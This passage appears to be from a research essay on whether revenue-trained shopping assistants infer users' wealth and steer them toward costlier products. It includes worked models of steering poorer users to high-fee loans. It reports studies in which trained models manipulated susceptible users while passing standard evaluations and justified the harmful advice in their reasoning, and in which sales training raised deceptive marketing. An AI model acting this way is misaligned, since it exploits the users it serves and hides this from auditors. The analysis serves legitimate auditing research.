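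An experiment with human shoppers could avoid most of these problems. After talking to an assistant, each participant would name the most they would pay for a product, and the researchers would draw a price at random. Participants whose figure was at least as high as the price would have to buy at that price, and the others couldn't buy. Participants would have no reason to misstate their figure, since it affects whether they buy but not the price. The researchers could compare these figures with a model's estimates from the transcripts.

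### Reading wealth from a model's internal activity

Researchers can find out what a model can infer about a user's means by asking it for an estimate or by examining its internal workings. As a language model processes a conversation, it represents the text at each layer as long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that takes one of these lists. For each possible label, such as low, middle or high socioeconomic status, it multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the label with the highest total. Researchers fit the weights on some labelled conversations and test the probe on others.

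Yida Chen and colleagues used this method in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, and built a dashboard, TalkTuner, that showed users the readings during a chat. The socioeconomic probe was right 97% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for always guessing the most common of the three classes. This looked like strong evidence that the model represents how well off its user is.

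Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of that accuracy was already available from the text, using a basic classifier with no language model. The classifier saw only how often words, pairs of words and short strings of letters occurred. It identified socioeconomic status with 96% accuracy, and with 95% accuracy from the user's messages alone. The difference from the probe's 97% was within the margin of error, so the probe's result is no evidence that the model had worked out anything beyond what the wording plainly showed.

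Both figures are high because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with a given status, so the text displayed that status by design. Part of the signal also came from the writing style of the model that produced the text. When Garg trained the basic classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to 90%. Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. Chen and colleagues also used probes to steer the model's replies, which is a different kind of evidence that Garg didn't test.

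A revenue-trained assistant may not need an internal model of the user's wealth. If the frequency of certain words can separate rich users from poor ones, training can link those words directly to more expensive recommendations. An auditor who probed the assistant for a representation of wealth might then find none, even though the assistant was segmenting its users.

### What models infer from real conversations

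Models do much worse at inferring an attribute from conversations that weren't written to display it. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model, could infer seven attributes of each user from thousands of real conversations in the PRISM collection. The model did better than always guessing the most common answer for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. On education, the attribute closest to wealth among the seven, it scored 33.0 out of 100, about the same as random guessing, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 59.7. Probes on two smaller models usually beat simple guessing in some layers, but their scores were low.

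These results probably understate what an assistant could learn from a shopping conversation. Many PRISM participants were told to discuss their values or something controversial, which gave them little reason to mention money. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save computing costs. Income wasn't among the seven attributes.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then looked for what changes a model's advice, if not an inference about the user. They added the same questions, including what salary to ask for in a new job, to the end of many different conversations. The average recommended salary differed by at most $571 between the most distinct demographic groups, but recommendations after individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation had the largest effect. The models suggested higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel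 and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or job hunting.

They also compared pairs of users directly. With Google's Gemma model, recommendations for two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic differed by $1,494 on average. Being from different groups raised this to $1,508, and discussing different topics raised it to $1,678. Topic therefore had about 13 times the effect of group. But a model that responds only to topics can still treat groups differently, because some groups discuss certain topics more than others do. In PRISM, younger users talked more about job hunting, and more highly educated users talked more about travel.

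The luxury result is more troubling than it may seem because it comes from a second collection, in which researchers supplied the opening for about three-quarters of the conversations. Some participants may have discussed luxury travel only because of the opening they received. In those cases the topic was not evidence of their means, but the model still changed its advice. An assistant can therefore segment users by a wealth cue even when the cue is wrong.

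Accuracy figures for income come mostly from synthetic text, because neither of these collections records what users earn. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me!*, report that Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, identified the income level of invented online commenters 51% of the time. After the researchers rewrote the comments to remove revealing details, accuracy fell to 41% for income, while accuracy for location fell from 74% to 7%. There are only a few income levels, so some of the 51% was probably lucky guessing. Current models would presumably do better on the same text, but the text would still differ from real conversations.

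Zaman and Garimella worked with the actual household incomes of 212 Indian participants, who reported them and donated their Google searches, YouTube histories and ChatGPT conversations. Searches revealed income better than chats did, while chats were better for age, education and voting preference. They attribute the income result to the transactional nature of search. If they are right, a conversation about buying something should reveal more about income than the average chat does, and a company such as Google, which holds both searches and chats, has an advantage over one that sees only chats.

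### What memory adds

Many assistants now carry information from one conversation to the next. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT's memory stores facts when a user asks it to, and stores others unprompted if they seem likely to be useful later. OpenAI's rules exclude sensitive data such as race, religion and health unless the user requests otherwise. These rules would treat a preference for business-class flights as an ordinary travel preference, although it also suggests wealth.

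Memory lets an assistant combine cues that mean little separately. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how scattered references to part-time work, rent and university deadlines in a person's posts can together indicate income. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) shows how a system can combine such cues from chats. Its software extracts observations from up to 100 of a person's recent ChatGPT conversations, retrieves related observations from earlier ones, and has a model draw conclusions from the combination. For shopping, the most useful memories might be of past reactions to prices, because they are evidence of what the user accepted or refused.

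A longer history doesn't always reveal much more about a user. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the first 5% of a user's history already contained most of the information about gender and country. Evidence of income may accumulate more slowly, since people mention rent or a salary less often than they reveal their country through spelling and place names, but this is a guess.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested how models maintain a profile over eight rounds of simulated conversation with two invented users. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 started with three facts and built profiles of more than 120 attributes, which is unsurprising because they were instructed to keep earlier entries. But the test found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in the profile of a user who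 later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. If an assistant concludes from Ana's board meeting that she is wealthy, it may likewise keep showing her €310 hotels when she is paying for a family holiday herself.

### Income, willingness to pay or neither

A single conversation doesn't reliably reveal income. Models seldom find direct evidence of it, and in real conversations they can't even infer education well. The near-perfect scores for socioeconomic status come from text that models wrote to signal it. Memory and search history probably help, but none of these studies shows that they make income estimates reliable.

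Willingness to pay for a particular product is probably easier to infer than ability to pay, because a shopping conversation is about that product and usually includes reactions to its price. An assistant could plausibly tell that Ana would pay more than Ben for a hotel in Lisbon, even if it couldn't estimate either person's limit to within €50 or tell whether they were spending their own money. So far, the evidence that assistants can rank buyers even this roughly comes from simulated buyers. But steering only requires the assistant to choose among a few products, so a ranking that is right more often than chance might be enough to make it profitable.

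## When using wealth cues raises revenue

Even a rough ranking of buyers can be worth money to a deployer, but only under certain conditions. A small model makes them explicit. The assistant sees wealth cues s and chooses a recommendation a. The user gets a benefit U and the deployer gets revenue R, and both depend on the recommendation and on the kind of user. The assistant picks whichever recommendation has the highest expected value of

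U + λR

where λ is the revenue weight. At λ = 0, only the user's benefit counts. As λ grows, the choice approaches the one that maximizes revenue alone.

### The gain from using cues

Consider revenue alone first. An assistant that ignores cues has to recommend the same thing to everyone, so the most it can earn is the average revenue from the best single recommendation. An assistant that uses cues can pick the best recommendation for each cue separately. The gain from using them is the difference:

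Gain = E[maxₐ E(R | a, s)] − maxₐ E(R | a)

E(R | a, s) is the expected revenue from recommending a to users who give cue s. maxₐ takes the largest value of this over the possible recommendations, and the outer E averages the result over the cues users give.

The gain is never negative, because an assistant that sees the cues can still ignore them and earn the same revenue as it would without them. The gain is zero when the same recommendation earns the most revenue from every user, because the cues wouldn't change the choice. The same reasoning applies with U + λR in place of R.

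However, the argument assumes that users behave the same way whether or not the assistant uses their cues. If they adapt, using the cues may not raise revenue. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) shows this in its simplest model, where a monopoly seller commits to a pricing policy and faces rational customers whose valuations stay constant. That seller doesn't profit from basing prices on past behaviour. Ana, too, could stop mentioning board meetings if she knew what mentioning them cost her. This is probably a weak defence in a chat, since people seldom know which of their words reveal their wealth.

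### An example with two rooms

Suppose an assistant can recommend a room at $100 or one at $250, and the deployer earns a 10% commission on either. Half the users are well off. When the assistant recommends the expensive room, 50% of them book it, compared with 10% of the other users. When it recommends the cheap room, 60% of both groups book it. The expected revenue per conversation is the booking rate times the commission, which is $25 for the expensive room and $10 for the cheap one.

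| Policy | Well-off user | Other user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap room for everyone | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Expensive room for everyone | $12.50 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Expensive room for well-off users, cheap room for others | $12.50 | $6.00 | $9.25 |

Perfect cues therefore raise revenue by $1.75 per conversation, or 23%, over the best uniform policy. The whole gain comes from the poorer users, who wouldn't book the expensive room. A deployer that cares only about revenue would otherwise show everyone that room, but the cues let it show poorer users a cheaper one.

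The same figure limits how many users the assistant should be willing to lose to get better cues. If a question about budget revealed each user's group perfectly, asking it would raise revenue unless it drove away more than about 19% of users, since 81% of $9.25 is roughly $7.50.

Real cues are sometimes wrong. Suppose the assistant guesses each user's group correctly with probability q, whichever group the user belongs to. If it follows its guess, average revenue is

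½[12.50q + 6.00(1 − q)] + ½[6.00q + 2.50(1 − q)] = 4.25 + 5q

Following the guesses earns more than the $7.50 from showing everyone the expensive room only if their accuracy, q, is above 0.65. At 60% accuracy, the assistant would earn $7.25. The rule that information never lowers revenue still holds, because it assumes that the assistant knows how reliable its cues are and ignores the ones that aren't reliable enough.

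The threshold depends on the mix of users. If only a fifth of them were well off, the best uniform policy would be to show everyone the cheap room, which would earn $6.00. To earn more by using cues to find the few users worth steering, the assistant would need to be right about 68% of the time. Alavi and Nozari's simulated buyers suggest that this accuracy is feasible when inferring willingness to pay, but nobody has measured it with real shoppers.

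### The revenue weight at which steering starts

Now suppose steering a well-off user to the expensive room instead of the cheap one reduces the value that user gets by 4 units on average. Steering that user also raises expected revenue by $6.50, from $6.00 to $12.50. This raises the assistant's objective if 6.5λ is greater than 4, so the assistant starts steering once λ exceeds about 0.62.

For the other users, steering lowers revenue by $3.50, so no positive λ can justify it unless it benefits them. With perfect cues, an assistant below the threshold shows everyone the cheap room, and an assistant above it segments. Poorer users can decline here, whereas the earlier commission example assumed that Ben would book whatever the assistant recommended, so a large enough λ would have led it to recommend the €310 hotel even to him.

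When wealth cues are imperfect, the decision to steer depends on p, the probability the assistant assigns to a user being well off. Suppose that steering harms a user in either group by 4 units. Showing the expensive room changes expected revenue by 10p − 3.5 dollars, so the assistant steers only if λ(10p − 3.5) is greater than 4.

| Accuracy of cues | Cheap room for everyone | Segmentation | Expensive room for everyone |
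|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | λ below 0.62 | λ above 0.62 | never |
| 80% | λ below 0.89 | λ above 0.89 | never |
| 60% | λ below 1.6 | λ from 1.6 to 8 | λ above 8 |
| 55% | λ below 2 | λ from 2 to 4 | λ above 4 |

A cue that is right 60% of the time is useless to a deployer that maximizes revenue alone, but an assistant that also gives some weight to the user's benefit, with λ between 1.6 and 8, would use it to segment users. That weight makes the cheap room the default, and even a weak cue can be enough to switch the choice to a more expensive room for people who seem rich.

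These thresholds are sharp because the model assumes perfect maximization. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original language model. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses one when training a language model to write advertisements that increase revenue. Under such a penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of a recommendation by e raised to its advantage divided by the penalty's weight. At λ = 1, the expensive room's advantage for a well-off user is 6.5 − 4, or 2.5. If the original language model recommended that room to well-off users 30% of the time and the penalty's weight were 1, training would raise the rate to 84%. Many models already tend to recommend expensive rooms to executives, which would make this behavior easier to train.

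*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) uses a similar formula to analyse how models recommend flights. It also adds a weighted benefit to the user and a weighted benefit to the company, but divides the price by the user's total wealth, so an extra $150 counts 400 times as much for someone with $500 as for someone with $200,000. This probably exaggerates the difference, but it points the same way as the earlier commission example, in which overspending hurt Ben more than Ana.

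When Wu and colleagues fitted the formula to the models' choices, most models responded to how much the user would benefit, but less consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) partially replicated *Ads in AI Chatbots?* using the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased recommendations of the more expensive sponsored flight by 78 to 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most 7 points. Both experiments relied on instructions, and they suggest that a model instructed to favour sponsors adapts to the user's wealth without weighing how much the deployer would earn. Training on revenue could teach the model to weigh those earnings.

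### When poorer users are the more profitable target

In the hotel example, having little money protects a user from steering because it makes a sale less likely, but some other products sell better to people who are short of money.

Suppose people ask an assistant how to pay for a $500 car repair. It can recommend an ordinary loan, which pays the deployer $20, or a high-fee short-term loan, which pays $60. Well-off users take the ordinary loan 50% of the time when it is recommended, and the high-fee loan 5% of the time. Poorer users get the ordinary loan only 10% of the time, because most of their applications fail, but take the high-fee loan 40% of the time. If the groups are equal in size, the deployer earns $6.00 per conversation by recommending the ordinary loan to everyone, $13.50 by recommending the high-fee loan to everyone, and $17.00 by recommending the ordinary loan to well-off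 users and the high-fee loan to poorer users.

Steering a poorer user to the high-fee loan now raises expected revenue by $22, from $2 to $24. Even if the user lost 11 units of value on average, almost three times the loss in the hotel example, the steering would start at λ = 0.5. Steering a well-off user to the same loan would lose the deployer $7. The objective has the same form as before, and nothing in it refers to poverty.

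Many models will make this kind of recommendation. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote well-known payday lenders when "necessary for the user's benefit", then had a customer in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Nine models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. The test shows that most of these models wouldn't refuse to carry out the profitable policy, but it doesn't show that they would single out poorer users, because every customer in it was in financial trouble.

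Presentation may matter a great deal in selling credit. Barro and colleagues describe a field experiment, published by Bertrand and others in 2010, in which a lender mailed loan offers to more than 50,000 former clients. Showing one example loan instead of four had the same effect on demand as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. A chat reply that describes a single loan may likewise produce more demand than a comparison table.

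### When every optimal policy must respond to wealth

The two examples needed booking rates and commissions, which outsiders rarely know. A method from causal modelling can identify a possible incentive without them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, and that number affects the results, so the lecturer has both the means and a reason to take it into account. Student illness would also affect the results, but the lecturer can't know about it in advance. The lecturer does know the reviews of their latest paper, but these are irrelevant to the results.

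Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the formal definition. A policy responds to a variable if, in at least some circumstances, changing that variable from outside would change the decision. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. They also prove a test that uses only a diagram of causes and effects:

1. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, and from each piece of information that the decision-maker has to the decision.
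2. Delete the information arrows that can't help, meaning those from observations that reveal nothing more about the payoff once the decision and the other observations are known.
3. Look for a chain of arrows leading from the variable to the decision.

A response incentive exists for at least some probabilities and payoffs if there is such a chain, and for none if there isn't.

Their main example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this hypothetical case, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the quality of education, and education influences grades. Gender has no effect on grades, so the test deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction. It keeps the arrow from high school, which leaves a chain from race through high school to the prediction. The model may therefore have an incentive to respond to race,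 even though race is not one of its inputs.

In a hotel conversation, wealth influences both what users say and what they book. The cues help predict bookings, so the arrow from the cues to the recommendation stays in the diagram, which connects wealth to the recommendation through the cues. A response incentive is therefore possible, but whether it exists in the room example depends on how accurate the cues are. If they are perfect and revenue is the only goal, the only optimal policy shows each group a different room, so it responds to wealth and the incentive exists. If the cues are right 60% of the time, the optimal policy shows everyone the expensive room, so there is no incentive, even though the diagram is the same.

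The test's result also depends on which variable is examined. Suppose Ana's job determines both her wealth and her talk of board meetings, but her wealth doesn't affect what she says. If she inherited a fortune and kept her job, the assistant's reply would stay the same. The test would then show a possible incentive to respond to her job but none to respond to her wealth, even though the assistant still showed expensive rooms mostly to wealthy people. An auditor who asked only whether wealth causes the recommendation would miss this pattern. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022) uses a broader measure that covers such cases, where a model depends on a feature statistically related to a sensitive attribute.

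Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires knowing the causal structure and can't compare the strength of different incentives. The test also covers only optimal policies. If there is no incentive to respond to wealth, at least one optimal policy ignores it, but others may not, and a trained model may not be optimal. An assistant could still segment users because of a pattern it learned in pretraining.

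### Why withholding income data fails

If a deployer deletes users' income from the assistant's inputs, the assistant may still segment them, and the grade example shows why. The university's model never had access to race, and the incentive disappeared only when Everitt and colleagues removed the high school, which was a proxy for race.

Suppose the hotel assistant starts with each user's exact income and earns $9.25 per conversation. The deployer then deletes the income data, but the remaining cues still identify the user's group correctly 80% of the time. Revenue falls to $8.25 per conversation, but segmenting users still earns $0.75 more than the best uniform policy.

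Deleting every cue that is accurate enough to use alone might not be enough either, because weak cues can combine. In the same example, a revenue-maximizing assistant shows the cheap room only if it puts the chance that the user is well off below 35%. One cue with 60% accuracy can lower that chance from 50% to only 40%. Two such cues with independent errors lower it to about 31% when both point to a poorer user, and the assistant should then show the cheap room. The extra revenue is only about 11 cents per conversation, but a chat may contain dozens of cues.

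Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool provided a real-world test of this approach. The tool took a list of people from an advertiser and found similar users to show advertisements to. After settling a discrimination lawsuit in 2019, Facebook introduced a version for housing, credit and job advertisements that ignored age, gender, ZIP code and several other profile fields. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared the two versions using the same lists and advertisements. When the list contained only women, the advertisement reached an audience that was 96.1% female with the original tool and 91.2% female with the version that ignored gender.

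Other data about users' behaviour carried much of the same information, and the researchers don't think Facebook implemented the change incorrectly. They tested gender, age, race and political views rather than wealth, which may be harder to infer. But Facebook at least had a list of fields to delete, whereas in a chat the cues are part of the request. An assistant that couldn't see that Ana needs a quiet room before a board meeting would give her worse advice.

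### What removes the incentive

The incentive to use wealth cues disappears if revenue doesn't depend on the recommendation. A deployer that earns only a flat subscription fee gets the same amount whichever room the user books, so it gains nothing immediately from using the cues. Satisfied users may renew more often, but that gives the deployer a reason to tailor advice to what users want.

With a fixed fee per booking, using wealth cues raises revenue less reliably. At $15 for either room, the cheap room earns $9.00 from users in both groups, more than the expensive room earns from either, so the assistant shows everyone the cheap one. But if well-off users booked the expensive room 70% of the time, showing them that room would earn more. The assistant would then be showing each user the room they are most likely to book, which may serve users well if they judge the rooms correctly.

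Equal commissions work only if the amounts are equal. In the room example the rates are already the same, and the problem is that 10% of $250 is more than 10% of $100. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who knows the probability q that product A suits a customer better than product B. The adviser recommends A if q is at least

q* = ½ − (f_A − f_B) / 2w

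where f_A and f_B are the commissions and w is the adviser's concern for suitability, in money. If the commissions are $25 and $10 and w is $30, the adviser recommends A even when there is only a 25% chance that it is the better match. If they are equal, the cutoff is one half, whatever their size. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011) gives the example of two firms that both pay $1,000 or both pay $10,000: the broker considers their products equally in either case.

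Bonuses can undo this. *Nonlinear Incentives and Advisor Bias* (Honda and Inderst, 2017) finds that when firms can make pay depend nonlinearly on sales, advice becomes biased even if the firms are otherwise identical. For instance, if a hotel chain pays extra after the hundredth booking of the month, the ninety-ninth customer is worth more to the deployer than the commission alone.

A deployer that maximizes revenue alone also has no incentive to use wealth cues when they are too weak even in combination, or when price differences are small. At the booking rates in the example, steering well-off users to the better room raises revenue only if that room costs more than $120.

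The last limit on steering is the loss of repeat customers. Steering a well-off user earns an extra $6.50 now. If a loyal user would bring in another $30 over the following years, steering is profitable unless it raises the chance of losing that user by more than about 22 percentage points. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of the people whom a model openly persuaded noticed any bias. Even if everyone who noticed left for good, the deployer would roughly break even.

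A deployer could also overlook such losses. In *TourMart*, a proposed method for auditing travel assistants, Liu (2026) points out that a test of completed bookings gives the same result whether an assistant found a better match or steered the traveller to a worse room with a higher commission. The damage may also appear only after the test has ended. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of advertisements for almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora. Over 21 months, listeners were about three times as sensitive to advertising as a short test would have suggested. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, a study at Google, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that poor advertisements teach people to ignore later ones. This led Google to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

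Users of other services hardly react to advertising. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave some Facebook users a browser extension that hid 82% of the advertisements in their feeds, and their time on the site rose by only 6%. People may respond even less to steering because they can't see it, although steering costs them money as well as taking their attention.

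Fear of losing customers may also lead a company to change which users its assistant steers, rather than stop the steering. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' model, the most profitable policy is to show more advertisements to users who mind them less. In their data, 67% of the daily variation in how many advertisements people saw came from stable differences between users, which is consistent with such a policy. A company whose assistant could tell which users were unlikely to leave would have a similar reason to steer those users more.

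## Whether training on revenue produces segmentation

Even if steering is profitable, an assistant may not learn to do it, because training can only reinforce behaviour that the model happens to try, and only if the reward can be distinguished from random variation. *Learning to Sell* shows that training on profit alone can teach a model to tell buyers apart, but this is only indirect evidence about steering by wealth.

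### How a reward teaches without instructions

Reinforcement learning trains a model on a reward. It makes whatever the model said before a high score more likely, whether or not those words helped earn the score. Over many conversations, the effects on irrelevant words cancel out, because those words come before low scores as often as high ones.

In the earlier example of the $100 and $250 rooms, suppose that everyone who mentions a board meeting is well off and everyone who mentions a night bus isn't. Recommending the $250 room earns more commission when the user mentions a board meeting, so training makes that recommendation more likely in such conversations. Recommending the $100 room earns more when the user mentions a night bus, so training makes that recommendation more likely there. The model can learn to give different recommendations after different words without estimating anyone's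 wealth.

A model might also learn the simpler strategy of recommending the expensive room to everyone, which can raise revenue because that room earns more than the cheap one across both groups. Higher revenue after training therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned to segment its users.

### How untrained models price

A model that starts out as a timid seller could gain a great deal from the simpler lesson. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), three untrained language models tried to sell packages of options for a Mercedes to simulated buyers, in 7,500 negotiations each. The models saw each buyer's income band, age band and main use for the car, but not what the buyer would pay. They had up to five rounds to agree a price, and were instructed to earn a profit and not to aim only for immediate acceptance.

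| Seller | Deals closed | Average profit per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Random offers | 57.7% | $6,572 |
| Simple concession rule | 72.7% | $14,774 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 |

The models nearly always sold in the first round, at prices that left most of the possible profit with the buyer. A longer prompt with more detail about the situation made DeepSeek's model concede even more, and its average profit fell to $4,143.

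The concession rule opened at about 2.2 times the list price of the options and gradually came down to 1.1 times. It used the list price and the buyer's counter-offers, not income, yet earned more than twice as much as the best model. Training on profit could therefore increase earnings a lot by teaching a model to open high with everyone, even if the model ignored income. The gap would probably be smaller with real customers, who may be less willing to pay these prices. Lei's simulated buyers accepted 73% of the rule's deals, even though it never sold below 1.1 times the list price.

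### A seller trained only on surplus

The seller in *Learning to Sell* learned both to hold out for better prices and to choose its buyers. Liu and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. In each training episode, it faced three buyers and three similar products and could send seven messages in total, at most three to any one buyer. The researchers drew each buyer's valuation of each product at random, between 40% and 115% of the list price.

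They also made opening offers an unreliable sign of what the products were worth to a buyer. Whatever that value was, each buyer had a 50% chance of opening with offers of only 25% to 30% of the list price.

The reward at the end of an episode was

(sum of price − cost over the products sold) / (sum of list price − cost over all products)

Any part of a price above the list price didn't count toward the score. Selling everything at list price would score 1, and selling nothing would score 0. If the seller broke a rule, for example by quoting a price below cost, the episode ended with a score of −1.

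| | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of list-price surplus captured | 0.184 | 0.425 | 0.315 |
| Share of sold items going to the buyer who valued them most | 0.544 | 0.687 | 0.560 |
| Share of the best buyer–product pairs that the seller proposed | 0.554 | 0.844 | 0.604 |
| Items sold | 66.2% | 64.7% | 78.1% |
| Episodes ending in a broken rule | 43.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

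The surplus more than doubled, although the seller sold no more items than before. This comparison calls for some caution because the first four rows leave out episodes that ended in a broken rule, which were 43.3% of the untrained model's episodes. GPT-5.4 is a cleaner comparison because it almost never broke a rule. The trained seller captured about a third more surplus than GPT-5.4 did.

The seller largely stopped breaking rules within the first 15 training steps. Over the first 20 steps, it also closed fewer deals because it had begun to refuse low offers. Its deal rate recovered once it learned to make effective counter-offers.

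One published episode illustrates the difference training made. Three buyers were bidding for three video recorders, and all opened with low offers for the cheapest one. The second buyer offered $10 but would have paid up to $252 for the best recorder. In its reasoning, the untrained model inferred from this offer that the buyer "may be budget-conscious", and it sold them the middle recorder for $100. No remaining buyer could afford the best recorder, so it went unsold.

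When the trained seller played the same episode, the second buyer opened at $15. The seller reasoned that the offer was low but that the buyer might still have money for a better recorder, and then sold them the best one for $240. It sold all three recorders and scored 0.81, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. In this episode, the trained model tested what the buyer could afford by quoting a high price, whereas the untrained model had drawn a conclusion about a buyer's means without enough evidence.

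In training, a buyer who would pay a lot for one recorder was no more likely to pay a lot for another, so the simulation had no equivalent of wealth, which raises what a person would pay for many things at once. Liu and colleagues came closest to simulating wealth in a later test with five buyers and five products, where they multiplied all of a buyer's valuations by a single random number between 0.5 and 2. The trained seller, with no further training, captured 0.499 of the surplus, compared with 0.299 for the untrained model. It sold 37.2% of items to the buyer who valued them most, compared with 28.9% for the untrained model. These percentages are low partly because the same buyer could value all five products most but could buy only one.

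In the test, what the seller had learned still worked when some buyers were generous on every product. The seller may not have recognised those buyers as generous, though, since it could have judged their interest in each product separately. It also gained nothing by charging a generous buyer more than the list price.

### When reinforcement learning favours closing the deal

A different reward can have almost the opposite effect. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first held a tournament between five off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model bargained as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations in which each side had a secret price limit.

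The strongest seller, o3, opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded enough to close 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides, and it kept 77.0% of the surplus from those deals. Its share ranged from 67.7% against another copy of o3 to 88.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest as a buyer. Bergemann and colleagues call this price discrimination through successive offers, in which the seller starts high and finds out how far it must come down for each buyer.

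This strategy came partly from the models' instructions, which recommended ambitious opening offers and gradually smaller concessions. It also responds to how much a buyer resists, which isn't the same as ability to pay. A poor buyer who gives in quickly could pay more than a rich one who haggles.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained two smaller Qwen3 models, first to imitate negotiations by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Before this training, the 14-billion-parameter model, as a seller facing GPT-4.1, closed 97.3% of the deals that could benefit both sides and kept 39.4% of the surplus in them. Imitation raised its share of the surplus by at least 15 percentage points but cut its deal rate to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning raised the deal rate to 99.0%, but the seller's share fell back to 40.2%.

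Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward. Apart from some points for following the format and bargaining consistently, the model earned its share of the surplus if it made a profitable deal, and nothing if it walked away or made a deal at a loss. Refusing a deal therefore never earned it more than accepting one. When no profitable deal was possible, the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 0.5% of negotiations after imitation and in 4.0% after reinforcement learning.

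Reinforcement learning still increased the seller's average surplus per negotiation, as the reward was meant to do. Across different price ranges, the imitation-trained sellers kept between 51% and 68% of the surplus in the deals they closed. The 14-billion-parameter seller closed 49.3% of its negotiations, so it earned at most about 34% of the surplus per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it earned about 40% by accepting less on each sale and making twice as many sales.

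Liu and colleagues' reward favored selective selling. A sale below cost was worse than no sale, and an early sale at a low price used up a buyer and a product that might have earned more elsewhere. With only one buyer and one product, a seller that held out for a better price risked losing its only possible sale. The two experiments also used different models and opponents, so the reward may not fully explain the difference in results.

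A hotel assistant is closer to the game with one buyer, because it seldom runs out of rooms and a sale to Ben doesn't prevent one to Ana. So what it learns would depend on how the deployer scores a sale. In the two-room example, one point per booking works like a fixed fee and favours offering everyone the cheap room, whereas a reward equal to the commission favours segmentation.

### Singling out susceptible users

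An earlier experiment is closer to the case of Ana and Ben in one respect, because the cues were personal traits and prices played no part. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, and the others didn't. Background information about each user hinted at whether they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made their own decisions.

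Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held without the hints about gullibility, when the two groups differed in other ways. Any trait that predicts the reward, including wealth, might therefore serve as a cue.

But these groups were unusually easy to separate by their ratings, since the same reply could please one and displease the other. Ana and Ben, by contrast, would differ only in how likely they are to book a given hotel. The model was also rewarded for approval rather than revenue, and a language model supplied the ratings.

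Testing average behaviour would probably miss this kind of targeting. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. Reading the model's reasoning might not help either. When asked to reason before replying, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An assistant that had learned to steer Ana could likewise justify the €310 hotel by citing her need for a quiet room.

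Training for sales can also make a model less honest with everyone. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write product pitches that competed for simulated customers. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. All the customers read the same pitches, so the models could learn to exaggerate but not to segment. In a private chat, a model could learn both, though exaggeration may be easier to learn because it doesn't depend on reading the user correctly.

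### Training on real sales conversations

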